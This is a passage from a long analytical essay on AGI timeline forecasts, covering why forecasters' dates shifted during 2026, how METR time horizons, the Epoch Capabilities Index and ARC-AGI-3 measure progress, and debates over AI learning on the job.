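The milestones in the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed between January and November 2026, and Kokotajlo's older forecasts are even less consistent. In November 2020 he gave 2030 for a "point of no return", and in 2023 he gave 2027 for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Lifland had to infer Kokotajlo's two earliest medians, 2070 and 2050, from the probabilities Kokotajlo gave for 2040.

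The 2022 tournament shows how much this can matter. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares its superforecasters' predictions for several milestones, some made during the tournament and others in a survey just afterwards.

| Question | Superforecasters' median answer |
|---|---|
| When will one system pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam and programming questions, and learn a classic Atari game? | 2060 |
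| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Will cheap AI be able to replace human labor fully, or transform the world to a similar degree? | 13% by 2070 |
| Will world output in some year exceed its previous peak by more than 15%? | 3.8% by 2070 |

A reader could cite the first row to show that superforecasters expect advanced AI by 2060, or the third to show that they think AGI is unlikely even by 2070. The answers were also sometimes inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072, a difference that two extra years can hardly explain.

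Changing a forecast's assumptions can move its dates, just as changing the milestone can. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. It then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Under that assumption, anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would give somewhat earlier dates, even without any news about the technology.

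Different definitions explain much of the gap between the panel's 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2027. The panel's AGI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. That is a demanding test, although TED-AI is demanding too. But definitions can't explain most of the movement in forecasts during 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved about two years earlier between January and August, while the definition stayed the same.

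### The wording of questions

The wording of a question can change people's forecasts of the same event. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, or one in 20. When the question asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million.

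In 2025, the institute gave its AI panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. Critics objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less had no lower option to choose. One of the institute's researchers replied that panelists were asked only for the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened.

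The more serious objection was to how the institute reported the answers. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, but presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities. Suppose a panelist is certain that the outcome will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. This panelist should answer 30%, despite not giving any outcome a 30% chance. Another panelist may see a 51% chance of a change so dramatic that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expect almost no progress. That panelist could defend answering either 51% (the average outcome) or 100% (the most likely one). The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now says the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

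The correction removed what had looked like a direct expert probability for very advanced AI by 2030. But differences in wording mainly affect comparisons between surveys. They can't explain why the same people changed their answers when asked an identical question twice about AI's impact by 2040.

### Small changes in a growth rate

Many forecasts extend a trend until it reaches some threshold, so a modest change in the growth rate can move a distant date by years.

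In his April 2026 update, for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, based on measurements. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. This second change was mostly a judgment about a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three working years takes about 12 doublings, or five and a half years at the old rate. The new rate cuts this to four years, and the lower threshold cuts it to three and a half, so the two revisions alone shorten the forecast by two years. Kokotajlo's actual dates were earlier than this calculation gives because he expected the doublings to speed up.

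In August the group preferred a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times more productive AI makes a company's programmers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until an Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift that would correspond to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo estimated these at 5, 2 and 20, which gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. But estimates of today's uplift varied widely. An internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. The formula gives a wait of 13 months with 4 and more than 44 months, until spring 2030, with 1.04. So two people who expect the same future trend can differ by two and a half years because they disagree about today's uplift.

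The same sensitivity caused a larger error in an earlier landmark forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, to estimate how much effective compute AGI would need. Cotra also estimated how fast the supply would grow, and the resulting forecast centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it was closer to 200%. Cotra had spent less time on the 30% estimate than on any other main part of the model, and it relied on a paper about image recognition, a task on which the easy improvements had already been made.

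To see the effect of this error alone, suppose AGI needs ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute and training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Reaching AGI would take 15 years if algorithms improved by 30% a year, but under ten if they improved by 200% a year.

This kind of instability can be reasonable. If the date is very sensitive to a rate that nobody knows well, a forecast should cover a wide range, and its median should move when the estimate of the rate improves. Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder had its 10th percentile in June 2027 and its 90th in October 2070. A two-year change in the median is small next to that 43-year range, so readers who see only the medians will overestimate how much he changed his mind.

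### Evidence inside companies

The METR report caused the most abrupt change in forecasts, and outsiders can't check much of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

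An observation that was so unlikely under a model should change someone's forecast, but it should also raise doubts about the model. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept the model and selected only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

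Zvi Mowshowitz was less sympathetic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, he pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, and that people inside the companies had been warning of short timelines for some time. In his view, anyone who changed their forecast a lot in November had made a mistake earlier. He seems partly right, but a company's statement about its own technology is weaker evidence than the same finding from outside investigators, so waiting for confirmation may have been reasonable.

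More data from inside companies would not move every forecast in the same direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI on their own staff's work, which suggest that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are more than 30 times as long. Secrecy does little to explain the longer forecasts of 2025, when people were mostly reacting to models they could use themselves. But it makes forecasts likely to jump when a company discloses something, and companies choose when to do that.

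### Shared charts and borrowed opinions

Many forecasters watch METR's chart of time horizons, so many forecasts move together when the chart's trend changes or the chart turns out to be misleading. Wiblin calls it "maybe the most-watched graph in AI". The AI Futures Project described it in April as the best single piece of evidence about coding automation, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict it. Forecasters would be more informative as a group if they used different evidence.

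The time-horizon curve that the group published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Actual progress up to early 2026 ran at 66% of the pace shown by that curve, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's actual model. Someone checking the scenario could have concluded that AI was well behind schedule or slightly ahead of it, depending on which curve they used.

In August the group tried to rely less on time horizons by adding coding uplift and revenue as separate methods. All three gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the methods were not fully independent, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views.

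Forecasters also borrow from each other directly. The Anthropic surveys pointed to a doubling time of about three and a half months for uplift, but Kokotajlo used five, partly because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it was longer. In 2021 Lifland's timelines roughly matched those of the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. Muehlhauser (2016) found similar overlap in a well-known collection of earlier AI forecasts, about 70% of which came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people whom one interviewer had contacted in 2011 and 2012.

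Deferring to a well-informed colleague is often sensible, but readers go wrong when they count the two opinions as independent. Deference is hard to measure because people who see the same new model on the same day will also change their forecasts together without copying anyone. In the 2022 tournament, participants discussed their forecasts in teams. The spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% over the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. So discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement, but with only nine of those experts, the tournament can't show much more than that.

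Wiblin's account of late 2025 gives some reason to suspect that mood affected the forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began rising faster in September 2024 and continued at that rate. GPT-5 was on trend when it came out in 2025, but the public treated it as a flop. Forecasters who followed only this index would have had little reason in 2025 to predict a later arrival for AGI. Coding agents became much more useful that December, which was real new evidence. Even so, some of the swing probably came from overreacting to a disappointing launch and then correcting for it.

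### How much movement is reasonable

A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Their probabilities will change, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from what the forecaster already knows. A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to raise their probability of AGI by 2030 already has reason to raise it today.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% today, and a research result due next year will move that estimate to either 80% or 20%. The two results must be equally likely, because 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. If the forecaster thought the favorable result had a 70% chance, today's estimate would have to be 62%. The forecast is certain to move by 30 points next year, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

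Large changes therefore don't prove irrationality, but there is a limit to how much movement to expect. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p and ends at 0 or 1 once the answer is known, the squares of the changes add up to p × (1 − p) on average. Starting from 50%, the total is 0.25, which is equivalent to about six changes of 20 percentage points or 25 changes of 10 points.

A hypothetical forecaster gave AGI by the end of 2027 a 50% chance in early 2025, 20% a year later and 50% again now. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved roughly this way, although the 20% is a guess. The squares of the two 30-point changes add up to 0.18, and the final move from 50% to 0% or 100%, when the question resolves, will add another 0.25. The total of 0.43 is well above 0.25, the average for a calibrated forecaster who starts at 50%. But some calibrated forecasters will exceed the average by this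 much, so one person's record on one question can't settle whether that person is calibrated.

These rules apply to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030. A median date, however, moves later as time passes without AGI, by exactly one year per year if the hazard is constant. So a forecaster whose median moved a year later during 2025 may have been consistent. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years, so the passage of time explains only part of that change.

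The order of the changes is more suspicious than their size. Kokotajlo has changed his forecast about 11 times since 2018, moving it earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a sequence with so few reversals would occur about one time in 18. Lifland's median also moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. These runs suggest that both men adjusted too little at each step and so had to keep adjusting in the same direction. The evidence is weak, since several of the changes were small, the two forecasters influence each other, and medians can drift predictably.

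Forecasters can also revise too little, and on AI's abilities this has been the more common mistake. The tournament participants, the surveyed AI researchers and Todd all expected less progress than occurred. By 2025 a forecaster could have noticed this and raised near-term predictions in advance. It is less clear that AGI dates needed the same correction. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on the idea of an intelligence explosion, predicted that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years and another 32% within 50. These predictions were all wrong, and only the 42% who expected it to take longer than 50 years could still be right.

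## Can test scores and task lengths show how near AGI is?

Forecasters judging how near AGI is rely most on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen fairly regularly, so they are easy to extend to 2030, but it is much harder to say what value of either would mean that AGI is close. Test scores might still be a steadier guide than expert opinion, because they don't depend on a forecaster's mood or on what colleagues think.

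### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals start each task with little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

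An AI model then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it write and run code. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which P is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which P is 80%.

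GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through those two points reaches 95% success at just under four minutes and 99% at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks would ruin the result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on every task of that length.

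Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. Results from later models confirmed the acceleration. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

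By September 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take a person more than 16 hours with 50% success, and tasks that take about three hours with 80% success, according to 80,000 Hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, apparently with 50% success, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

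### What the trend implies for 2029

A working month of about 167 hours is 5.8 doublings from three hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 9.4. The table shows when AI would complete tasks of these lengths with 80% reliability, for two starting points in September 2026.

| 80% horizon in September 2026 | Task length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Working month | August 2028 | early 2030 |
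| 3 hours | Working year | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 7 hours | Working month | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 hours | Working year | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |

Three hours is probably too low a starting point, because it matches METR's May result for Claude Mythos Preview and companies have released better models since. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours. The benchmark-based estimates that Naam criticizes imply six to nine hours. But the starting point matters less than the doubling time, since raising it from three hours to seven brings the dates forward by only five to nine months.

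From three hours, the 80% horizon would grow to about 2,800 hours by the end of 2029 if it doubled every four months, and to 150 hours if it doubled every seven. That 19-fold difference is much larger than the likely measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

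A time horizon of 2,000 hours or more at the end of 2029 would rule out a return to the old pace of doubling every seven months. A horizon near 150 hours would mean that the pace since 2024 had not continued. If the horizon were only 40 hours, it would have doubled less than once every ten months on average, and neither trend would have held.

A 40-hour time horizon would also be strong evidence that AGI had not arrived, because people routinely complete longer projects. But a long horizon would not show that AGI was near. METR's tasks are well defined, so AI could reach long horizons on them even in Todd's long scenario.

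The worked example of a 2030 without AGI ended with probabilities of 7% for the fast scenario, 44% for the medium one and 49% for the long one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an 80% horizon above one working month is 95%, 80% and 50% under those three scenarios. Observing such a horizon would then raise the medium scenario to 53% and lower the long one to 37%. A shorter horizon would change the probabilities more, lowering the medium scenario to 26% and raising the long one to 73%.

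### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the ECI by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, using the scores of different models on different tests. This lets it compare models that took different tests and add harder benchmarks when top models score close to the maximum on old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024.

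Naam reports that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's trend. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both measures depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers. The index can also rise at different speeds in different companies. Anthropic's internal version has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

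If the ECI keeps rising at its present rate, it will be more than 40 points higher at the end of 2029. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for AGI, because no score on the index corresponds to AGI. The ECI is better for judging whether progress has slowed than for judging how much more is needed.

### Why benchmarks saturate early

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to stay hard for a long time. About a quarter of its original problems resembled math olympiad problems, and the hardest quarter would normally need a specialist in the relevant branch of mathematics. In late 2024, o1 could solve hardly any of the problems. Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it in September 2026, just over a year after the set's release.

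Scores like these often surprise forecasters because a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while almost every problem is too hard, quickly once many problems come within reach, and slowly again near 100%. If the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) quadruple every six months, a model that starts at 4% will score 14%, 40%, 73% and then 91% over the next two years. A forecaster who extended a straight line through the first two scores would predict a final score of only 44%.

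The S-shape explains only part of the rise in FrontierMath scores. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled between December 2024, when OpenAI claimed 25% for o3, and the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%. They then rose about 23-fold in nine months, as the score reached 94%. These comparisons are rough because test conditions differed, but underlying ability must have improved quickly too. Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning.

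A saturated benchmark gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, but neither score shows how much harder a test the model could have passed. Long-range forecasts of individual benchmark scores are therefore of little use. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast future AI's scores on benchmarks that did not exist yet.

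Epoch AI's next step was FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a computer can check. AI had solved six by September 2026. Unsolved problems are harder for AI to exhaust, but they are difficult to use as a measure of progress because nobody knows how long a person would need to solve one, and a problem may turn out to be far easier than it looked.

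### METR's longest tasks run out

METR has had a similar problem. It warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models were failing too few. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

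The evidence for how long the longest tasks take people is also weak. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates. With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have a larger effect on the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve fitting that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less.

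The November tasks raise the ceiling, although most of their human times are estimates too. Still, noisy measurements have not been a good reason to expect slow progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within seven weeks, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week is about 40 hours.

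Another problem is that making tasks ten times longer may not always make them harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

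This finding makes the acceleration since 2024 look more impressive. The 50% horizon rose from four minutes to 40 in 21 months, mostly across the easier range of task lengths, and then from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in 14 months, across the harder range. But Fithian's result shows that the relationship between human time and difficulty can change, and it might change again for tasks that take people a month or a year.

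### Steeper or flatter

Some forecasters expect the trend to steepen. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued that people use much the same skills on a project of a few months as on one of a few years, so an AI that had mastered the shorter projects might soon manage the longer ones. Others expect the trend to flatten as growth in compute slows. METR saw no sign of slowing in its original data, which fitted a steady exponential better than a steepening curve. It also warned that data from before a slowdown can't show where the curve will level off.

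Small changes in the doubling time take a while to show up in the data. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at three hours and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon is 24 hours after one year. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it is 31 hours, and if each takes 10% longer, it is 20 hours. Measurement error could easily hide these differences.

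After three years, in September 2029, the steady trend gives a horizon of about 1,500 hours and the slowing one about 320. The steepening trend gives thousands of working years, and a few months later its formula gives an infinite horizon, meaning that task length no longer limits the AI. Forecasters can't settle this disagreement with current data, but they probably could by the end of 2029 if someone has built tasks long enough to test these predictions.

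### Which horizon would an Automated Coder need?

Even a perfectly measured trend would not show what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon is enough. An AI might finish year-long programming tasks and still not be able to replace a team that has to decide what to build.

Plausible task-length thresholds for AGI range from one working month to three working years, a difference of 5.2 doublings. Two forecasters who agree on the trend could therefore disagree about the date by 21 months if the doubling time is four months, or by three years if it is seven months.

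Greenblatt thought in 2025 that horizons would lose much of their meaning beyond a month at 80% success. His median estimate was that fully automated research engineering would take about two more years from there. Adding two years to the dates in the first row of the table above gives August 2030 at the four-month pace and early 2032 at the seven-month pace. His estimate is more than a year old and was largely a judgment, but it shows how AI could pass the month-long mark in 2028 and still be unable to replace engineers by the end of 2029.

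### Half the time, on tidy tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected to the 50% standard. He argued that reliability is the main weakness of generative AI, and that a graph of tasks completed half the time doesn't address it. He noted that METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and more at 95%. An employer would hesitate to give a week's work to a system that fails half the time, especially if finding the failures takes almost as long as doing the work.

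METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects higher standards to show a similar trend. If GPT-5's curve keeps its shape and horizons double every four months, AI will reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about ten months after it reaches 50%, and 99% almost three years after it reaches 50%. Marcus's objection would then be a reason to expect a delay rather than a halt. But nobody has measured the 99% trend. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had begun to diverge after moving together for a long time, possibly because of noise in the 50% figures.

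A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its researchers rated how messy the tasks were on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks also leave out most of what makes office work slow, such as finding out what a client wants or persuading a colleague to help.

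METR replies that AI does worse on the messier tasks in its set but has improved on them at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends, although the horizons themselves differed greatly. If AI improves at messy work at the same rate from a lower starting point, its performance there will follow the same path some time later.

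The length of that delay depends on the size of the gap. Naam's gaps between benchmarks and real work, 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, amount to just over five doublings, or about 21 months at the four-month pace. However, Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI has been growing, the opposite of what METR's reply would lead us to expect. METR's evidence also comes from tasks in the lower half of its own messiness scale, so it can't show that the pattern holds for the upper half.

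OpenAI's data show progress on real work. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far below the horizon of a working week on METR's tasks. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved. If staff now give them harder tasks, the success rates understate the progress.

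A small test at Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. So employers and forecasters can't yet use the ECI to tell when AI will be able to do a whole job.

### Tests for 2029 and 2030

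The 80% time horizon should still be useful in 2029 if METR keeps adding harder tasks, and so should the ECI if Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks. The current version of FrontierMath is already useless for this purpose, and by then AI may well have solved too many of the problems in Open Problems for it to be useful either. Scores at 95% success would help to answer Marcus, but measuring them would require a large set of carefully checked tasks.

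Another measure, METR's expenditure horizon, compares how much AI and people can each improve on the same problem for a given amount of money, rather than scoring them pass or fail. The horizon is the budget below which AI achieves more than people and above which it achieves less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model achieved a gain of about 1.5%.

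This measure has no fixed top score, so it could show whether AI's advantage extends from small budgets to large ones. But one trial on one kind of problem is too little to support a forecast, and the human costs were very uncertain. METR would need to repeat the trial on many research problems, preferably before AI has made most of the easy improvements.

The most urgent new tests are month-long and year-long tasks with measured human times. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its expenditure trial, one person's attempt at a month-long task costs about $25,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost over $2 million, which an AI company could easily afford but an independent evaluator might not. The same number of attempts at year-long tasks would cost $27 million and would have to start by the end of 2028 to produce human times by the end of 2029.

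Recruiting professionals to do the timed tasks may be harder than funding the work. Their times are supposed to show how long the tasks take without AI, and fewer professionals work without it each year. In an earlier METR study of programmers' speed, people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Evaluators could record human times for long tasks now and keep the tasks secret until AI systems are capable enough to be tested on them.

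Researchers would also need human experts to grade a fixed sample of real work, including some ill-defined projects, in the same way every year. The need is clear from METR's November tests, in which staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the best model's designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Two results can't establish a trend, but annual grading that starts now would produce four or five by the end of 2030.

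## What would show that today's AI lacks something essential?

Developers can make a model very good at tasks whose results a computer can check, because the model can practice them millions of times. Skeptics expect this to bring spectacular results in mathematics and programming, but much weaker ones in jobs where the goal is vague, the work takes months and nobody knows for a long time whether it went well. If they are right, AI could master nearly all existing benchmarks and AGI could still be decades away.

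### The case against checkable tasks

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies train their models on large numbers of purchased practice environments, each of which teaches a particular skill, such as building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this effort is mostly wasted if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

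Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and it isn't worth building a training program for every small task in every laboratory. In his view, people are valuable because they can pick up such tasks from a brief explanation.

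Steve Newman made a related argument about productivity in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, using a rule from computing called Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Here p is the share of working time spent on tasks AI can do, and s is how many times faster AI does them. If AI does 60% of a job instantly, the worker becomes at most 2.5 times as productive. For a tenfold gain, AI must take over at least 90% of the job, no matter how fast it works.

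A task may be hard for AI even when its results are easy to check. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* asks why AI has improved slowly at using ordinary websites and software, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. One reason is that developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming problem, but a real shopping site would block a thousand agents practicing the same purchase. Developers have to build imitation sites instead, which takes a lot of labor. Mathematics and programming are both easy to check and easy to practice at scale, so success in them is weaker evidence about other work than it might seem.

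### Learning on the job

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. Further training on new material tends to overwrite what the model has already learned. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, over 35 years ago. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts such models with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately while the neocortex changes slowly.

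In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared working with AI to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. In December he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic were more optimistic. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looked, and Douglas, a researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

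By Patel's standard, Douglas's prediction has not come true. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. Yet he now predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. He expects AI to become good enough at AI research to close the gap with human experts itself, making as much progress in one year as it made from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

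This nearly reverses Patel's position from eleven months earlier, when he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a human-like learner. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the mathematics results of 2026 are central to his new argument. Patel's example shows that someone can believe today's AI lacks something essential and still expect AGI by 2030.

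AI may also not need to learn as people do. A model can already use whatever fits in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. If the window could hold six months of work, the model might not need to change its parameters. Patel doubted that written summaries could do the same job. He had seen a coding agent undo an improvement after summarizing its memory, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

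Ryan Greenblatt argued in reply to the June essay that AI's disadvantage was one of degree. AI was less reliable than people at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, he said, but it was improving at both. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best people.

### Learning from few examples

According to The Decoder, François Chollet argues that those pursuing ever-larger models have confused memorized skill with general intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It designs its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI.

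The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, require the solver to infer a pattern from a few examples. The best language models improved only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and Chollet wrote that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder explains that the scoring squares the ratio of a human baseline's actions to the AI's, so an AI that takes ten times as many actions earns 1%. People solved every game, but leading AI scored 0.26% when ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March.

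| Reported by | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading AI at launch | 0.26% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
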